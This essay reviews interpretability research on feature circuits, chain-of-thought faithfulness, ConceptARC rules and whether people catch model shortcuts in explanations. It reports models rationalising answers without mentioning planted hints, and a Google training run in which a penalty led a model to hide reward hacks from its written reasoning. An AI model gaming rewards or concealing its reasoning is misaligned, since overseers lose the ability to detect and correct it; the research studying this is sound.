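The classifier's circuit had 67 features. The researchers looked at the passages that activated each feature most and the words it made more or less likely, then decided whether it was relevant to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. The table shows the results of this method, which they call SHIFT, on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the output matched the person's gender, where 50% is ideal, and the last column shows profession accuracy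 for the worst-performing of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retraining used the original one-sided biographies, so the improvement required no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. For comparison, the researchers also used the balanced labels, which the human selection had not used, to automatically choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these gave the same profession accuracy as the human selection, 88.5%, but lower accuracy for the worst group, 62.9%.

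The judgement supplied the decision that gender shouldn't count, which was missing from both the circuit and the training data. That decision applies the standard of relevance. Someone who wanted only the best guesses about the general population, where most nurses are women, might have kept the gender features. The researchers also knew which signal they had planted, which presumably made it easier to recognise. A person looking for an unknown shortcut wouldn't have that help and might approve a feature that looked relevant but responded to the wrong thing.

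People can also judge only as many features as they have time to read. In a separate study of how the same language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, Marks and colleagues limited the circuit to 86 parts so that they could label them all. Its faithfulness was only 0.21. A larger circuit would have captured more of the mechanism but taken longer to judge.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a faster way to find feature circuits and compared it with SHIFT on the same set of biographies. Its classifiers predicted profession about as accurately as SHIFT's or slightly better, and their outputs matched gender close to 50% of the time. The method also needed fewer features and much less computing time, which makes it more practical for large models. However, the unwanted signal was again gender, which the researchers knew about in advance.

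## Written reasoning that openly shows a bad argument

Tracing a circuit takes special tools and a lot of work, but anyone can read a chain of thought. If the text describes how the model actually reached its answer, a reader can find a bad argument just by reading it. This sometimes works, but a chain of thought may also contain an argument, good or bad, that the model didn't rely on.

### Working or rationalisation

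A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on all the text before it, including the model's own words. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, then uses that written result to calculate the perimeter as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.

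The same text could also be a rationalisation. The model may have memorised the answer for this triangle, in which case it would have answered 30 whatever it wrote first. A reader can't tell the two cases apart from the text alone, so researchers change the text and check whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023).

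One of their tests cuts the text short and makes the model answer at once. If the model still answers 30 after the first line, it didn't need the other lines. Another test inserts an error, such as changing the 13 to 14, and lets the model continue. If it answers 31, it was using the written number, and if it answers 30, it probably got the 13 from somewhere else.

Both tests have gaps. If a model ignores the inserted 14, it may still normally rely on what it writes, but have noticed this mistake and corrected it without saying so. If it adopts the 14, then text can affect its answer, but when nobody alters its reasoning, the model might reach the same answer without writing any.

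In a third test, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Barez and colleagues describe two well-known versions. In the first, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In the second, Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have cautioned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

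In one case, researchers could compare the written reasoning with the computation inside the model. They gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had started from the 4 and worked backwards to the 0.8. A reader who checked only whether each line followed from the last would have missed this, because the invented cosine was the number the derivation needed.

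### Three questions about the same text

The faithfulness of a chain of thought, the soundness of its argument (whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows), and the correctness of the answer vary independently.

| Written reasoning | Faithful? | Sound? | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triangle's third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30 | Yes, if the model used the 13 | Yes | Yes |
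| 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, when the model used a different method | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 9 − 19 is 17 − 19, which wraps around at 97 to 95 | Yes, if the model used the 17 | No | No |
| 15% of 80 is 80 × 0.2 = 12 | Probably not | No | Yes |

The last row comes from *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026), which uses it as an example of a correct answer with bad reasoning. The text uses 0.2 where it should use 0.15, and it gives 80 × 0.2 as 12 when the product is 16. A model that really had multiplied 80 by 0.2 would probably have answered 16, so the 12 likely came from somewhere else. The bad written argument is therefore poor evidence that the model's mechanism is bad.

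A faithful account of a bad mechanism should at least lead to the model's actual output. A study of visual puzzles collected hundreds of such accounts.

### The rules behind correct puzzle answers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI models have overtaken people on the original version. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* whether the models had found the rules the designers intended.

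They used ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. In the text version, each grid was a table of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule in ordinary English. The stated rule was part of the model's answer, separate from its chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't publish for o3.

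The researchers compared each rule with the designers' own and put it in one of three classes. A "correct-intended" rule captures the intended idea. A "correct-unintended" rule fits all the examples in the puzzle but relies on something else, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, which Claude found. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended, though it gave the wrong output for the new grid. The o3 model proposed removing all the smallest objects, which doesn't fit the examples.

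In another puzzle, the input is a strip of colours and the output should be the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the code numbers of the colours that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This happens to give the right colour, but the rule depends on the code numbers, which the designers meant to be arbitrary.

The table shows the results for the text version, in which the models could also write and run Python code.

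| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| Humans | 73.0% | about 7% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people at producing grids, but about 98 of its 363 correct grids came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the examples. The researchers also counted words and found that human rules mentioned objects and shapes more often than the models' rules, which more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

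The comparison with humans is less certain than the 27% figure. About 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true human figure could well be above 7%. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they couldn't have used the code numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested, but they reply that earlier claims about human-like reasoning in AI relied on this same text format.

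Classifying the rules also took judgement. When four people independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The models' rules also varied between attempts. Each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same class every time in only 54–56% of the cases that could be compared. The 27% therefore describes how often o3 gave such rules, and doesn't show that it has a fixed strategy for any particular puzzle.

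When the models saw pictures, however, grid accuracy underestimated how often they found the intended rule. Only 29.2% of o3's grids were correct, but 40.0% of its rules were the intended ones. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misread the size of the grid or failed to carry out a rule they had stated correctly.

### Why a matching output falls short of faithfulness

Beger and colleagues checked by hand whether the models' grids followed from their stated rules. The grids did in over 90% of the cases examined, whether the grid was right or wrong. They treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning, but acknowledge that it is not a guarantee.

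A match between the reported rule and the grid does not show that the explanation is faithful, because several rules can produce the same grid. Suppose a strip of colours has the codes 2, 5, 7. Picking the middle colour and picking the second smallest number both give 5, so a model that used one rule but reported the other would pass the check.

One could separate the two rules by recolouring the middle square so that the strip becomes 2, 9, 7, changing the examples to fit both rules, and running the model again. The middle colour is now 9 and the second smallest number is 7, so an output of 7 would support the rule about numbers. Mayne and colleagues use this kind of prediction to score explanations, but the 90% figure doesn't include it. The match does rule out some unfaithful explanations, such as a stated rule that would have produced a different grid.

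Even if the stated rules are faithful, the unintended ones aren't obviously bad. Beger and colleagues say they don't consider them incorrect, only mismatched with the intended ideas. The examples in a puzzle fit both the intended and unintended rules, just as the pictures of stars and moons fitted both shape and position. Nothing in a table of digits indicates that the digits are arbitrary labels. The researchers add that reasoning unlike a human's can be an advantage, such as when finding new patterns in protein sequences.

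Whether Claude's rule for the strip passes depends on the standard. The rule fits the examples and gives the right output, but it fails if it has to match the idea the designers wanted to test. It would also fail if it had to give the same answer after someone renumbered the colours, which is a reasonable requirement for a rule about colours.

In a November 2026 follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues tested how well models' solutions work on new grids. They wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 new ones. Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of the original three. An independent person who saw the new puzzles named the intended concept 96.75% of the time, so the concepts are recognisable.

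The most accurate model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. One would expect these scores if models often found rules that work on only some grids, but also if they found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations. Puzzles clustered by the operation they required, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, rather than mainly by the designers' concepts. A puzzle about moving things inside a container, for example, was often closer to other puzzles about moving things than to other puzzles about containers. The models had therefore learned general concepts that apply across many puzzles, though not the ones the set was built around. As with probes, finding this structure in the activations doesn't show that the models use it to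 produce their answers.

### How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

The ConceptARC figure is for short rules for one kind of puzzle. Other researchers have looked for errors in full chains of thought. Their figures range from a few per cent to well over half, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Advani found that between 50% and 69% of correct answers from three small language models came with flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The tasks were school mathematics, science questions, and questions that require combining several facts. Three larger language models scored each reasoning step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and Advani counted a chain of thought as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

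Under this threshold, one wrong step can make a short text count as flawed but not a longer one. One wrong step in four gives an average of 0.75, which counts as flawed, while one in five gives 0.8, which passes. A two-step text with a single partial flaw also averages 0.75 and fails. Advani describes the reasoning in all the texts that fail as fundamentally flawed, which seems too strong. The score also doesn't measure whether the model went on to use the bad step.

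Asking models to fix such errors may not help. In Advani's experiments, asking the small models to critique their own reasoning tended to lower the score slightly. Giving them a passage with the relevant facts raised it, most of all on questions that combine several facts. But the experiments always supplied the right passage, which a real search tool can't guarantee.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model's final answer draws on the errors in its written reasoning. They split 1,260 chains of thought into small steps and used language models to mark which earlier steps each one drew on. Another language model judged whether the steps in mathematics and science problems were logically correct. In models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still correct, and 14.4%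 led to a wrong answer.

Many of the unused errors were in lines of reasoning that the model abandoned, and others were mistakes that it caught. In one chemistry problem, a model added 16 and 13 to get 31, checked, and corrected the sum to 29. Where a model explicitly corrected itself like this, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. So a long chain of thought with several errors may contain a good argument once a reader removes what the model withdrew. In a physics study, 24 of 237 chains of thought had a correct answer and at least one error, but only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument.

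Lee and colleagues determine whether a step was "used" by reading the text, but a step that the text drops could still have influenced the model. They compared their diagrams with a more direct measure, hiding one step from the model and recording how much its predictions for a later step changed. The two agreed little more than one would expect from the distance between steps alone. Their 79.6% figure therefore describes the written argument and is only indirect evidence about the mechanism.

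In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) ask whether each step is supported by a document given to the model. They call this context faithfulness and distinguish it from faithfulness to the model's own process. A step that contradicts the document can still be an accurate report of that process. A step that uses outside knowledge also counts as unfaithful in their sense, even if it's true.

In the hand-labelled test set from Pham and colleagues, 49.5% of the texts with at least one unsupported step still reached the correct answer. But they made the set difficult by building it from cases on which automated judges had disagreed, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

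An invented example shows why nobody should compare these percentages directly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. There are errors in the reasoning for 40 of the right answers and all 20 of the wrong ones. Each of these 60 texts contains five wrong steps, four of which the model abandons. Then:

- 40 of the 80 correct answers come with an error, or 50%, which is roughly what Advani measures.
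- 40 of the 60 texts with an error reach the correct answer, or 67%, which is what Pham and colleagues measure.
- 240 of the 300 wrong steps go unused, or 80%, which is what Lee and colleagues measure.

All three figures describe the same model on the same day. The real studies also used different models, tasks and definitions of an error. Together they support the modest claim that a correct answer often follows text containing mistakes. None of them shows how often a mistaken argument produced the correct answer.

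### Illogical steps that the text does not admit

The ConceptARC models wrote out their odd rules. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for reasoning that hides something, using ordinary questions with no planted hints.

In the main experiment, models answered a question comparing two things, such as the areas of two towns, and then the same question with the two swapped. Yes can't be the correct answer to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Each model answered every question in 7,400 such pairs ten times, with step-by-step reasoning. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than the other and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to that kind of question.

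The rates ran from 3.2% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for reasoning to 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one pair about two films' release dates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes 25 of 25 times to one version and 23 of 25 times to the other. It gave different dates for the same film to support these answers, and further checks showed that it had not learned the real date. Each answer looks like a reasonable argument from a date, so a reader would have to see both versions to notice the problem.

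More reasoning didn't always help. When the researchers raised Claude's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text), the rate of unfaithful pairs rose. The model had often declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but under the higher one it sometimes kept reasoning until it invented a reason to answer yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret these patterns as rationalisation, in which the model leans towards yes before it produces the facts. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which date the model recalls, and that the date might then determine the answer. In that case the text would be a faithful report of a bad premise. As evidence against this alternative, they found that probes could partly predict the leaning from the model's activations before any reasoning began. They don't claim to have settled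 the direction of cause and effect.

The researchers also looked for errors that a model silently repairs. In one problem about counting bananas, a character had eaten 70 and had twice as many left. The model wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which makes no sense here, and a few lines later used y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment. Such repairs occurred in at most about 2% of correct answers on any problem set. The researchers suspect that the models had seen many of these problems in training and remembered the answers.

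Their third experiment, which used 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, provides the closest contrast with ConceptARC. Models sometimes reached the correct answer through a clearly illogical step and presented the step as sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, summed a geometric series that has no finite sum, without indicating that this isn't a legitimate proof. The researchers found similar steps in solutions to the December 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain all of them.

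It's harder to say what these steps show about faithfulness. If the illogical step did produce the answer, the text is a faithful account of an invalid argument, and its only fault is omitting that the argument is invalid. If the answer came from elsewhere, the text is unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues call the steps unfaithful partly because the same model, in a separate conversation, could recognise them as illogical. But a model may be able to spot a mistake when asked without having known about it while making it. The researchers concede that they haven't proved the models were taking shortcuts rather than making honest mistakes.

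Their automated judge also wrongly flagged 73 of 2,817 steps in real solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, probably because those solutions are terse. The researchers therefore checked the flagged answers by hand.

### Whether the text means anything

Researchers often treat a chain of thought as an explanation without testing it. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 with "chain-of-thought" or a similar term in the abstract, and used GPT-4o to classify extracts from each. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the text reflecting the model's computation, including 3.1% that relied on the text for safety or to justify deploying a system. Central claims depended on this assumption in 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous systems, though these groups are small. The count doesn't show that the assumption was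 false in those papers.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and colleagues argue that the text a model writes before its answer need not mean anything. When training rewards a model for correct answers, the intermediate text can help by changing the calculations that follow, whether or not those calculations use what the words mean to a person. If so, asking whether the argument is sound is a mistake, because the text may only resemble an argument. The researchers worry that this resemblance gives users false confidence.

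Their main evidence comes from a companion paper, *Beyond Semantics* (2025). The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm before each answer so that a program could check every step. The models often gave a correct path after an invalid series of steps. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with steps from different mazes. These models did about as well, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

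This shows that intermediate text can help without being a valid argument. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, which, unlike the maze models, have learned from an enormous amount of human writing in which later sentences depend on what earlier ones mean. Kambhampati's side can reply that such training also makes a model better at producing convincing text, so readability is not evidence of meaning. The reversed questions and planted hints support that reply.

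People who favour reading chains of thought usually make a more limited claim than the one Kambhampati attacks. They argue that on problems too hard to solve in one pass, a model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is likely to reveal at least part of the work. Lee and colleagues offer some support for this. When a reasoning model commented favourably on one of its earlier steps, that step was correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when the model expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when its comment was negative. This pattern would be surprising if the comments were mere filler. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that most of the responses they examined were faithful. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has argued that people overstate the problem of unfaithfulness, because other ways of explaining a model have it too and produce less expressive explanations.

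A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the text is an explanation. A comment that correlates with correctness can be a useful warning without describing how the model reached its answer. Much of the dispute seems to come from people using the text for two different purposes. Someone monitoring a model for cheating needs the text to mention cheating often enough to be worth reading. Someone who wants to know why a model made a diagnosis needs the text to include whatever caused the diagnosis, which is a much stronger requirement.

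Barez and colleagues take a position close to this middle one. They recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but testing them before treating them as explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting a model's answer than for certifying it. A bad written argument is a reason to check the answer, but even a good argument may omit the bias that produced the answer.

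### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A chain of thought that reveals bad behaviour can stop doing so if developers train against it. In October 2026, Google reported an accidental example involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, but features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to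 36.4%.

These are percentages of hacks, not of all tasks. If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 11 would be silent. A 26% increase would bring the total to 126, with about 46 silent, so the number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled. This estimate is rough because Google measured features associated with hacking and didn't count every hack directly.

The penalty changed the model's explanation more than its behaviour, so someone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. Similarly, training on heat maps moved the highlighted region while the network kept using the shortcut. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, although the evidence comes from one small run and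 one comparison.

Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google tolerates text that openly describes cheating so that people can still find the cheating and correct it by other means.

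## Whether readers notice that a mechanism is invalid

Google's tolerance of text that openly describes cheating is useful only if somebody reads the text and recognises the cheating. Heat maps, probes and circuits are also useful only if somebody recognises the invalid mechanism they show. In the invented X-ray example, a perfectly accurate heat map highlights the metal marker that the classifier relies on. To catch this shortcut, a doctor has to see that the bright patch is the marker, know that markers have nothing to do with pneumonia, and then discount the classifier's output. If doctors managed each step 80% of the time, given that they had managed the earlier ones, they would catch the shortcut only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

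Most experiments measure only a reader's final judgement, so working out which step failed takes some inference.

### Looking for a feature that nobody has named

DeGrave and colleagues were already looking for shortcuts when they read their COVID-19 heat maps. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested people who had not been warned about shortcuts.

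They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew which classifiers used them. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of one age group and trained a classifier to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to images that the classifier had put in other groups. If the tag moved more than 85% of these images into the tagged group, they counted the classifier as relying on the tag. If it moved fewer than 10%, and the other planted shortcuts had equally little effect, they counted the classifier as normal.

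In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. They tested heat maps, lists of the most influential training images, and concept scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on a concept chosen in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

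| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations brought the median rating for the faulty classifier below 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know what to look for. The results in the table are a little better than that, since every kind of explanation lowered the faulty classifier's rating by at least a point compared with no explanation. But the training images also lowered the normal classifier's rating, and a rating near the middle of the scale wouldn't stop anyone from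 deploying a model.

Concept scores can show that a classifier relies on a tag only if somebody thinks to test for that tag. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, they couldn't distinguish the faulty classifier's scores from the normal one's.

In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a way to score how well different kinds of explanation do so. But a person may still miss what a high-scoring explanation contains.

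### Knowing that the feature is irrelevant

A reader who sees the feature also has to know that the model shouldn't use it. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) studied this with 59 people and a simulated AI that classified pictures of railway trespassers as dangerous or not. Each explanation consisted of five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five showed a person at the same distance from the tracks, the AI was using distance, and if the distances varied, it wasn't. Likewise, if all five had the same background scenery, the AI was using the scenery, which had no bearing on the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that if the pictures were too similar, the AI might not work well on new ones.

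Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. On average, they gave it 60.1 when it used distance and 48.5 when it didn't, as one would hope. They gave it 55.0 when it used the background and 53.6 when it didn't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 rated it about the same whether or not it used the background, 14 rated it higher when it did, and only 5 rated it lower.

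The researchers invented the AI, so its explanations were accurate by definition and unfaithfulness can't account for the result. But some participants may never have noticed the repeated background, while others may have noticed it and thought it harmless. The ratings don't distinguish the two. Müller and Klausing point to earlier studies in which people did detect biases from similar explanations. The features in those studies were easier to isolate, such as a watermark on a medical image.

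### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians' knowledge that pneumonia is a lung disease protects them from being misled by a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and gave them real cases of acute respiratory failure, with X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

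Each clinician assessed two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Output only | Output and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

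The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This benefit isn't statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to show that the maps were useless. They could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained the model to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians who saw such a map, with the collarbones and spine highlighted, still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

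The clinicians probably didn't think pneumonia was visible in the collarbone. They may not have read the map as an explanation of how the model worked, or they may have noticed that it looked odd and trusted the output anyway. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know this has little reason to treat a strange heat map as a warning.

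### A model with nothing hidden

A heat map leaves some doubt about what the model is doing, which showing people the entire model removes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The model was a formula for the price of a New York apartment. The simpler of its two versions added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output.

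The formula gives sensible prices for ordinary apartments but doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers therefore made up a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so the price is far too high.

In the first experiment, people who saw the simpler formula predicted the model's outputs best, so they had understood the mechanism by much the same test that Mayne and colleagues use for faithfulness. Yet people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The second experiment used prices typical of the whole country and had the same result.

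This gap disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but it was not significant among people who also saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message made people correct the price more. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

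The formula was a faithful explanation, so these were failures of the readers. But the researchers had used the same formula to design the test. They saw from the coefficients that extra bathrooms counted for too much, and invented an apartment to exploit this. The transparent model was very useful to experts looking for a weakness but slightly harmful to lay people trying to price an apartment.

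The formula's fault is also milder than the marker shortcut, because bathrooms are relevant to price and the rule fails only on unusual apartments.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Some results are more favourable. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training trying to understand radiology reports. On tasks where both the person and the AI had been wrong, people shifted to the right answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong one. One would hope for the same from Jabbour's clinicians.

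The kind of explanation and the reader's experience both seem to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. It also describes a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most. In the skin-diagnosis experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), however, explanations made lay people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both findings about experience would make sense if less experienced people rely more on explanations, which helps them when the AI is right and hurts them when it's wrong.

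A rise in accuracy may also come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with heat maps as well, but the last increase wasn't significant. A study like this provides little evidence about whether readers would recognise a bad mechanism, because the AI gave mostly good advice.

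*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study of people making diagnoses with a language model, in which training in AI literacy did not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily.

### Whether to blame the reader or the explanation

People may miss a shortcut because the explanation doesn't show it. Adebayo and colleagues could check this because they knew which classifiers used the planted tag. They compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog breeds, the kind of heat map in their user study scored 0.76 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.73 when it ignored the tag. Nobody could reliably use such similar maps to tell the two classifiers apart. For a blurred background in hand X-rays, the scores were at most 0.21 even when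 the classifier relied on the blur, so those maps barely showed the shortcut.

An explanation can also mislead people without containing any false statements. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everybody else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than the 94.8% from predicting that everybody passes. They showed 83 people some of its predictions, with varying amounts of correct but unhelpful detail, such as the model's accuracy and charts of each candidate's grades.

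People who saw all the detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also trusted it more than people who saw the least detail did. Nobody fully worked out the rule, but the explanations left it out, so the study doesn't show whether people would have objected to it if they had seen it.

The clearest way to separate the two causes is to vary the explanation while keeping the model fixed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with a classifier that researchers had biased using pictures of huskies and wolves. Participants learned to predict its outputs, and those who got uninformative explanations did worse than those who got none. Here the explanations caused the poor performance. In the apartment and railway studies, the explanations were accurate by construction, so the problem was with the readers, or at least with how the researchers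 presented the information.

Jabbour's study is harder to interpret. The highlighted bones fit what the researchers knew about the age model, which is some evidence that the map was faithful. But this is weaker evidence than an intervention like the marker swap in the COVID-19 study would give, and if the map was unreliable, a clinician would have been sensible to ignore it. An experiment that crossed valid and invalid mechanisms with faithful and unfaithful explanations could settle this, but none of these studies ran one.

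### AI monitors and errors behind correct answers

People can't read all the reasoning that language models produce, so researchers have proposed using other language models, called monitors, to check it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors find errors in physics solutions. The monitors had to find false statements in the text, so it didn't matter whether the text was faithful to the mechanism of the model that wrote it. A missed error was therefore the monitor's failure, provided the researchers had labelled the solution correctly.

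Three models each answered 79 very hard questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists checked 174 of them, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. 130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error in the reasoning.

Those 24 solutions contained four kinds of error. The last two columns show how often the eight monitors, on average, flagged each kind without and with the correct answer.

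| Kind of error | Solutions | Example | Without answer | With answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned or repaired | 8 | The solution gives a matrix's rank as 1, then later works it out correctly | 45% | 36% |
| In a side claim | 7 | The solution misdescribes a wave, but not the amplitude that the question asks for | 45% | 38% |
| Harmless slip in the mathematics | 7 | A mistaken factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels out | 57% | 55% |
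| Failure of the main argument | 2 | The solution argues from the wrong quantity | 88% | 56% |

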